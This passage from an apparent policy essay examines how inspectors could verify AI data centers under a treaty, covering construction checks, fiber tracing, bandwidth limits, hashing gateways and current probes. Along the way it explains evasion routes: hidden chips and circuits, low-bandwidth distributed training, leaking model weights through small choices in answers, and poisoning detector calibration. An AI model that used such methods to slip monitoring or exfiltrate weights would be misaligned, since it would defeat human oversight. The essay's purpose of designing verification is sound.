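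**Halls and risers.** Once the walls are up, inspectors can check for hidden space by comparing the building's outside dimensions with those of its rooms and risers, the vertical shafts that carry cables and pipes between floors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. The 3,300 chips would need about 670 square metres, which is hard to conceal behind a false wall. A builder would more likely declare the space as storage or offices, so inspectors should ask what each room's cables and pipes are for. Scher and colleagues propose that governments try to keep other kinds of computing out of these facilities, which would leave builders one less excuse for a room with many cables and pipes. Inspectors should also laser-scan the cable and pipe routes at this stage, before raised floors, ceilings and wall panels cover them.

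**Substation and transformers.** Each transformer has a plate showing its capacity, but a building normally has more capacity than it needs, in case a transformer fails. Suppose it has three transformers of about 40 MW each, so that two can carry the load if the third fails. Their combined capacity is about 120 MW, twice the declared demand. A dishonest owner could accept less reliability and use some of the spare capacity, so inspectors can't detect an undeclared 5 MW from the plates and have to follow the circuits further. They also have to look for power that doesn't come from the grid. Epoch's images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, show gas turbines beside the buildings, and a meter on the grid connection wouldn't measure any power these supplied. Once the substation is live, inspectors can still count the equipment through the fence but can no longer touch it.

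**Switchgear** consists of cabinets of circuit breakers that divide the power supply among the halls. Inspectors can use the wiring diagram as they would use Rokkasho's piping diagrams, and count breakers as they would count the nozzles on a tank. If the diagram shows 24 breakers and the cabinet holds 25, or a breaker labelled "spare" has a cable attached, the inspector traces the cable. Before the power is on, an electrician can do this by putting a test signal on one end and checking for it at the other, so inspectors don't have to trust the owner's labels.

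This check also supports Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that a complete shutdown would still work if all other monitoring failed, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. That is true only if the facility has no second power supply that inspectors don't know about.

**Generators.** Owners often install enough diesel generators to carry a building's full load in a power cut, so more generators than the declared load needs would be suspicious. A lack of extra generators is only weak evidence that there are no hidden chips. Epoch finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest sites, and hidden chips could do without backup because a training run can restart from its last saved state. The generators stay visible after construction, though builders may bury their fuel tanks.

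Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the pipes or ducts that remove it are harder to hide than the power cable. Of the hidden 5 MW, about 4.2 MW would go to computing equipment. Removing that much heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes a flow of about 100 litres a second, which requires supply and return pipes each roughly 25 cm wide. Inspectors should trace every large pipe before insulation and ceilings cover it, and record the capacity of each cooling unit. Air cooling needs large ducts or openings, which are at least as hard to hide.

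**Commissioning load tests.** Before the servers arrive, contractors usually test the power and cooling with load banks, which are large electric heaters. If the building draws 60 MW, of which the heaters use 50 MW and the cooling uses 10 MW, no large load is unaccounted for. Inspectors with their own meters would learn how much load the halls can support and how much power the cooling uses at full load. But the test can't replace the cable trace, because an undeclared circuit that is switched off draws no power, just as a water test at Rokkasho would have missed a branch behind a closed valve. The load test is probably the last good time for a full visit, since the chips are installed next.

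### Estimating power from satellite images

Inspectors who can't enter a site can still examine it from overhead images. Epoch identifies AI data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, rows of generators and substations. It estimates their computing power from the number and size of the cooling units, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost the same figure. At Abilene, six estimates of the total power of each building, based on different kinds of evidence, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

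The estimates can also be far off. Epoch at first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It produced these error figures itself, partly from reference data it had also used to adjust the model.

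For the imaginary building, that range would run from 36 to 70 MW, so the hidden 5 MW would not be noticeable. On a 1,000 MW campus, even the 240 MW needed to reach the highest ceiling could fall within the margin of error. An inspector on the ground could read each cooling unit's type and capacity from its nameplate, which would have prevented the Fairwater mistake in minutes.

Satellites are better at finding data centers than at measuring them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. They note that their 10 MW figure comes from this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

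### What the building can't show

A data center's power supply limits how many chips can run, but inspectors can learn little from it about what the chips compute. A hall declared for answering customers' questions with an existing model could be used to train a forbidden one without new cables. Baker and colleagues say that power measurements might roughly distinguish training from other work, but not precisely enough to verify detailed rules. They would rely on security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and information from staff.

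Building checks would still help those methods, because monitoring can only cover chips that inspectors know about. If the owner of the imaginary building provided perfect logs for 40,000 chips, those logs would leave out the other 3,300. Comparing power use with the declared chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, might reveal the extra chips, but the owner could run the declared ones at about 8% less power and keep the total at 60 MW. Inspectors who had traced the circuits would have a better chance of finding the extra chips.

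A more serious objection is that a cheater could put the 3,300 chips somewhere else. A separate 5 MW building is too small for satellites to detect reliably, and no inspector would be watching its construction. This is largely why Baker and colleagues treat design verification as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no known owner, so a cheater might not need to divert any from declared sites to fill a secret one.

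The objection that cheaters would build elsewhere is weaker for larger clusters. A separate 100 MW site would need its own grid connection and cooling plant, both visible from space, while a declared 1,000 MW campus already has both and a plausible reason to receive chips. Checking declared buildings would prevent cheaters from using such a campus to hide a cluster. For small clusters, the checks would mostly push cheaters to other sites, and the treaty would have to rely on informants and on tracking chips from the factory.

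### New chips in the same building

A reprocessing plant's tanks and pipes may stay in place for decades. Data-center owners replace their chips far more often, which can change a building's computing capacity even when its walls and power supply stay the same. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the site had the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and used 237 MW for computing, and projected the equivalent of 904,000 H100s and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The site would then do about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. At that efficiency, the hidden 5 MW could perform nearly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days instead of 2 × 10²⁵.

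Inspectors would therefore have to recalculate what a verified building can do whenever its chips change. The 90-day register and the notice of transfers in the draft treaty would give them the information, if owners reported truthfully. Inspectors could partly check those reports against the building, because packing more power into each rack often requires new cooling pipes and heavier cables. A treaty could handle such work the way the IAEA handles a modification to a nuclear plant, with advance notice and a new check of the affected parts. If new chips had the same power and cooling needs as the old ones, inspectors could detect the swap only by inspecting the chips themselves.

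### Fast construction, in phases

Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993, while the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). If inspectors came every three months, as they first did at Rokkasho, they would visit a one-year project about four times.

Inspectors would probably have to live nearby or insist on hold points in the building contracts, where work stops until they have checked it. Both options are expensive. Posting two resident inspectors at each of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks would take 198 people, compared with the roughly 250 inspectors the IAEA had worldwide in 2009. Stopping work would be unpopular with companies that are racing one another, but a stop of a few hours before the concrete arrives should cost little if inspectors are already on site.

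Inspections would be easier where companies reuse designs. Epoch recognized an Amazon site in Mississippi by its resemblance to another in Indiana. If a company builds the same design twenty times, inspectors can study it thoroughly once and then check each building for differences. They would also get better with practice, whereas reprocessing plants are so rare that most IAEA inspectors never see one under construction.

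When a campus is built in phases, one hall may be running while the next is under construction, and the owner may already have installed a substation sized for the whole campus. In the example, a 60 MW supply with only one 30 MW half in use would leave 30 MW spare, enough for 20,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors could seal the breakers for the unbuilt half and remove the seals once they had verified that half. They would also need to treat the plans for later phases as provisional. Construction of Fairwater's second phase paused in January 2025, for example, and inspectors should keep monitoring a paused site that has a live power connection.

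### Data centers that already exist

Many data centers have already been built, so it is too late to observe their construction. The 99 sites in Epoch's database have a combined 15,700 MW of computing power, and Epoch thinks the database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW.

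Scher and colleagues propose letting clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if the buildings that house them can be fitted with monitoring and security equipment. Otherwise the chips would have to move. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into a manageable number of monitored facilities. Their draft allows 120 days to locate and consolidate the chips, which leaves little time to study any one building.

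Inspectors could still check a good deal after construction, and far more easily than at Rokkasho. They can measure the rooms, follow the pipes and put meters on every known supply. During a planned shutdown, they can open the switchgear and test where the circuits go. Buried ducts are the hardest to check, but a cable has to surface somewhere to power anything, and inspectors can search the likely places.

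Inspecting a data center that is already running would disrupt its business, expose more of its secrets than a visit to an empty shell, and produce weaker evidence about anything under the floor. A treaty could accept these drawbacks for older buildings and require construction checks for new ones. Computing capacity is growing quickly and owners replace chips often, so an increasing share of the world's chips would then be in buildings that inspectors had checked during construction.

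## Checking a data center's network links and fitting instruments into it

An owner who hides no chips could still break an agreement by linking several declared halls to carry out one large training run. The floor plan and power supply would look the same whether or not the halls were linked, so inspectors also have to check the network.

### Two kinds of network

An AI data center has an internal network that joins its chips and an external one that connects it to the outside. Training a large model depends on the internal network, because thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and must combine their results every few seconds. This network has layers. In one current Nvidia system, fast links join 72 chips inside a rack and a separate network joins the racks, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Details Rack-Scale Engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Links inside a rack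 are often copper, while longer ones are optical fiber.

The external network carries customers' questions, the model's answers and the staff's commands, and it needs far less capacity than the internal network. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips serving customers at full capacity exchanges less than 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) of external traffic, while the links joining that unit to others like it could carry about 205,000 Gbps. By the same estimate, a data center with 200,000 chips has about 600 Gbps of external traffic, which six 100 Gbps links could carry. Cankaya based these estimates on published figures for one company's model and lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

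### Fiber entries as penetrations

A duct through a data center's outer wall, like a penetration in a Rokkasho cell, is easiest for inspectors to find while the wall is bare. A single undeclared opening can defeat the instruments on all the declared ones. Network taps, which copy passing traffic, work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

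A pipe's width limits what can flow through it, but a fiber's capacity depends largely on the equipment at its ends. Suppose a fiber carries 100 Gbps on one color of light. If the owner installs equipment that sends 80 colors at 400 Gbps each, the same fiber carries 32,000 Gbps with no change to the cabling through the wall. Inspectors should therefore count fibers rather than rely on declared speeds.

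Pipes fix where solution flows in a reprocessing plant, but a data center's owner can also reroute data by changing the settings on a network switch. If two halls share a switch for managing their computers, the owner could change its settings and use it to train a model across both halls. Some data centers keep their training, storage and management networks physically separate, and others combine them. Separate networks are easier to verify because joining them requires moving cables, which takes more work and leaves more evidence than changing a setting.

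### Checks while the building is open

Suppose an agreement requires two halls on a campus to stay separate. The owner declares two entry rooms, where outside cables come into the building. Each room receives one 144-fiber cable. The owner uses 12 of the 288 fibers and keeps the other 276 as spares. A spare fiber is much easier to misuse than a spare hole in a cell wall, because a technician can connect the fiber in minutes.

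| Check | What it establishes | How long the finding lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Count the ducts before contractors bury them | The number of underground routes between halls and off the site | Until someone digs or drills |
| Inspect the entry rooms | How many fibers arrive and where each one ends | Until someone pulls in a cable or moves a plug |
| Trace the cables between halls | Which halls have a physical connection | Until someone adds a cable, which can take less than a day in an open tray |
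| Test each fiber with light | Its length, joints and loss of light | Until someone alters it, but later tests can reveal the change |
| Seal spare ducts and cap spare fibers | That nobody has used them | As long as inspectors keep finding the seals intact |
| Search for antennas and dishes | That there is no visible wireless link that day | Possibly only hours |

The light test times reflections, as the test of Rokkasho's data cables did. If the drawing shows a 400-metre fiber but the test measures 2 kilometres, the fiber goes somewhere else.

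Inspectors can also learn from how much light a link loses, which engineers measure in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB means half the light is gone. By Cankaya's typical figures, 2 kilometres of fiber lose 0.8 dB and two connectors lose another 0.7 dB, for a total of 1.5 dB. A hidden splitter that diverts a tenth of the light would add at least 0.46 dB, which inspectors could notice by comparing the result with an earlier test. A well-made joint adds only about 0.05 dB and is easier to miss. The test can't show what equipment the owner will connect or what data it will send.

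Wireless links are the hardest to rule out during construction because the owner can add them later. Some use a beam of light between two rooftops. Taara says it installed two such links at a New Jersey stadium within hours and that they delivered up to 20 Gbps, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Taara Demonstrates 14-km Free-Space Optical Link with AT&T and Nokia*. Inspectors therefore need to keep monitoring the site after it opens. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes continuous monitoring of the perimeter and of everyone who enters. Sensors inside would detect suspicious radio and sound signals and send inspectors only an alarm.

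### What a bandwidth limit can stop

Once inspectors know every link between the two halls, an agreement could limit how much data the links carry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that Scher and Thiergart have explored such limits.

Suppose the halls are training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 2 bytes each, a full set of updates is 2 terabytes. In conventional training, the halls exchange updates after every step. Over a 100 Gbps link, one exchange takes at least

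2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds.

If the chips need 5 seconds to compute a step, they work for 5 seconds out of every 165, or 3% of the time. The halls would need 3,200 Gbps to exchange updates as fast as the chips produce them. A limit of 100 Gbps would therefore make conventional training across the two halls pointless.

### Training that communicates rarely

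Newer training methods weaken this limit. The best known is DiLoCo, published in 2023 and explained in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average their changes and start again from the result. If the two halls exchange updates every 500 steps, they compute for 2,500 seconds and communicate for 160, so the chips compute 94% of the time.

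Researchers have also made the updates smaller. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a model with 107 billion parameters over links limited to 1 Gbps. The groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, a mathematical approximation halved the size of each update, and the researchers stored each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Together these measures cut communication 1,000-fold (125 × 2 × 4).

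With the same savings, the two halls would exchange 250 gigabytes every 625 seconds. That averages 3.2 Gbps, and a single Taara link could carry six times that much. It is about 0.5% of the 600 Gbps that a large data center might exchange with its customers. A limit low enough to prevent this kind of training would also prevent the data center from doing normal business.

Other results support this. The method in *NoLoCo* (2025) doesn't require all groups to communicate at once. In tests with models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, its training steps were twice as fast as DiLoCo's at 1 Gbps and four times as fast at 0.1 Gbps. In simulations of two and eight data centers, the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than conventional training. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the groups synchronized only approximately,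 which reduced waiting and made training more robust to communication failures. The models learned about as well as with DiLoCo.

None of this proves that a company could train a leading model this way. The *DiLoCoX* run lasted only 4,000 steps and used a small text dataset, and the bandwidth figures for 2026 come from simulations. Researchers have mostly compared how well the models predict text and have done much less testing on useful tasks. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, cites work in which these methods became more effective as models grew and sometimes beat conventional training, so a treaty that assumes they will stop improving would be unwise.

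Each hall still needs enough chips to train its own copy of the model, so limits on chips remain useful. But inspectors need evidence of what data passes between halls, not just measurements of how much, and getting that evidence requires instruments.

### Provisions for the drawings

The table lists the main instruments and what designers would need to provide for each. The proposals describe most of the instruments but give little detail about the building. Cankaya's working paper leaves open how to install taps securely and supply them with power.

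| Instrument | Purpose | What to put on the drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Measuring the load of each hall | Space in the switchgear and protected signal cables |
| Current probes | Showing what kind of work a chip is doing | Room around the power cables inside each server |
| External taps | Recording traffic in and out | A locked rack in each entry room, with backup power and every external fiber routed through it |
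| Internal taps | Sampling traffic between chips | Fiber and optical parts that can tolerate the loss of some light |
| Cameras | Showing that nobody moves chips or cables | Clear views of the racks, with separate power and data lines |
| Seals | Showing that nobody has used spare ducts or fibers | Covers with sealing points that inspectors can reach |
| Evaluation room | Checking confidential records on site | Space for about three isolated, guarded racks |

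*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips. It also proposes joint monitoring of the entrances, for which a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough.

Early planning matters most for the internal taps. The simplest kind is a glass splitter that diverts a little light from a fiber, but some common short-range links don't have enough light to spare. Cankaya estimates that suitable optical parts would add about 0.1% to a data center's total cost if the owner ordered them from the start, and about 1% if parts had to be replaced later. For a $10 billion data center, that is $10 million compared with $100 million. The original order should also include authentication, since adding it late was expensive at Rokkasho.

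Inspectors couldn't record all the internal traffic. Cankaya suggests putting splitters on every fiber between units and using an optical switch to select one at random. Recording 0.01% of the 205,000 Gbps in the earlier example would produce about 20 Gbps, which one specialized processor could handle.

A building's designers can't do much about the links inside a rack. Copper can't be split the way fiber can, and Baker and colleagues say that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult. Cankaya expects that taps for copper links would need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of development before production. Some of Google's units contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire training run could happen inside one unit without crossing a tap between units. For such systems, inspectors would have to rely more on taps at the building's edge and on the storage network,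 where they could see when the chips load or save a model.

### Protecting model weights and customer data

An external tap that simply copied traffic would give inspectors customers' conversations and possibly the model's weights (its trained parameters). To avoid this, Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that all traffic entering or leaving the data center would pass through.

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's address information that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
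2. It calculates a hash of the contents, the kind of short code that could protect Rokkasho's scan files, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner puts the matching data into an isolated evaluation facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree.

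In Cankaya's working paper, this facility is inside the data center, so confidential data never leave the building. Checking records at random is efficient. If the owner has falsified 0.1% of them, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record.

Hashes don't hide the contents of very short messages. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, inspectors could calculate the hashes for all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend hashing at least 10 tokens together.

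The owner could also try to smuggle data out by hiding it in small choices within the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection because repeated computations don't always match exactly. A data center with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so it could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This rate is less useful for training across sites, because the 250-gigabyte update from the earlier example would take about 14 hours to send. The rate also assumes that every chip is serving customers, which would leave none for secret training. If the owner could make the model's answers exactly reproducible, inspectors could close most of this channel.

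Nobody has reported building the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 Mbps, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gbps link. Many of the parts exist. The German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, though it doesn't have to defend them against a hostile government that owns the building.

The design also assumes that no data can leave by another route. Inspectors would support that assumption by counting ducts, tracing fibers and searching for antennas during construction. Without such checks, the hashes could be accurate but cover only part of the traffic.

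### A trial of current monitoring

Inspectors might also learn what a chip is doing from the electricity it uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by clamping a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe measured the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total.

Kimpson first recorded the chip's current while the chip idled and answered requests, and fitted a program to recognize these permitted activities. The program raised an alarm when the current looked different from these activities for several seconds. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary requests. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

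The method depends on the quality of the first recordings, much as a tank measurement depends on calibration. The program uses one group of recordings to learn what is normal and another to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of the first group but kept it in the second, the threshold rose so far that the program missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors could discover this failure by running some known training as a test. But Kimpson also found that adding just 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings could make the program miss one form of hidden training, and the same test would not reveal this. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recordings closely. The best time to make them is probably just after the chips arrive, before the chips hold any customer data.

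Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and didn't test the program against an owner who adjusts the disguise to defeat it. A single false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate in this test were typical, 40,000 chips would produce about 109,000 false alarms a day. The probes on those chips would generate 128 Gbps of data, so the analysis would have to happen near the chips.

Two other trials in 2026 used labelled examples of training instead. Kimpson reports that their programs were 97% and 98% accurate on ordinary cases, but that one detected only 43% of training under a disguise that wasn't in its examples. The other's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% under a similar disguise, but rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a second test.

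### The owner's objections

Owners are likely to worry that inspectors' equipment will give hackers or foreign governments a way in. The case for the gateway is that it performs one fixed task, sends out only hashes and lets the owner check every bit. The evaluation facility is harder to justify, because computers that the inspectors trust would process the owner's model weights. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from there could be serious. A device rigged to leak data could reveal one bit each time it failed, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum number of failures. The facility would at least be small enough to guard strictly.

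The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* presents verification as something data center owners might want for their own security. It notes that some chips can already prove they are genuine. That proof may satisfy a customer, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust each other's chips.

Cost seems a weaker objection, at least for external taps. Cankaya estimates that the materials would cost $885,000 even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1. Internal taps would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of a data center's total cost, depending on where they are placed. These are paper estimates that leave out guards and inspectors, and Cankaya supports the idea and led the work on the gateway.

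Breakdowns and delays could cost more than the equipment. A 256-chip unit can earn about $100,000 a day, and a broken gateway on its only external link would stop that income, so owners would want a backup. Splitters have no electronics to break, but Cankaya concedes that losing even 0.5 dB of light would measurably increase failures across a large network. The gateway would also slow traffic slightly, but holding each packet for 10 milliseconds should hardly bother customers, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. If the original plans include the racks and fibers, installing the instruments shouldn't delay the opening much, whereas a retrofit could interrupt a running business.

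Trade secrets and privacy are harder to protect completely. Inspectors would learn the building's network layout and might be able to infer from the number of hashes how busy the service is. The owner would also have to keep the original data for as long as the agreement required. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 1,260 million gigabytes a year, requiring about €22.5 million of disks. The storage is affordable, but some companies promise customers that they will erase conversations immediately, which they couldn't do under this system. Encrypting the records wouldn't help, because the evaluation facility has to be able to read them. An agreement could shorten the storage period, but inspectors would then have less time to choose what to check.
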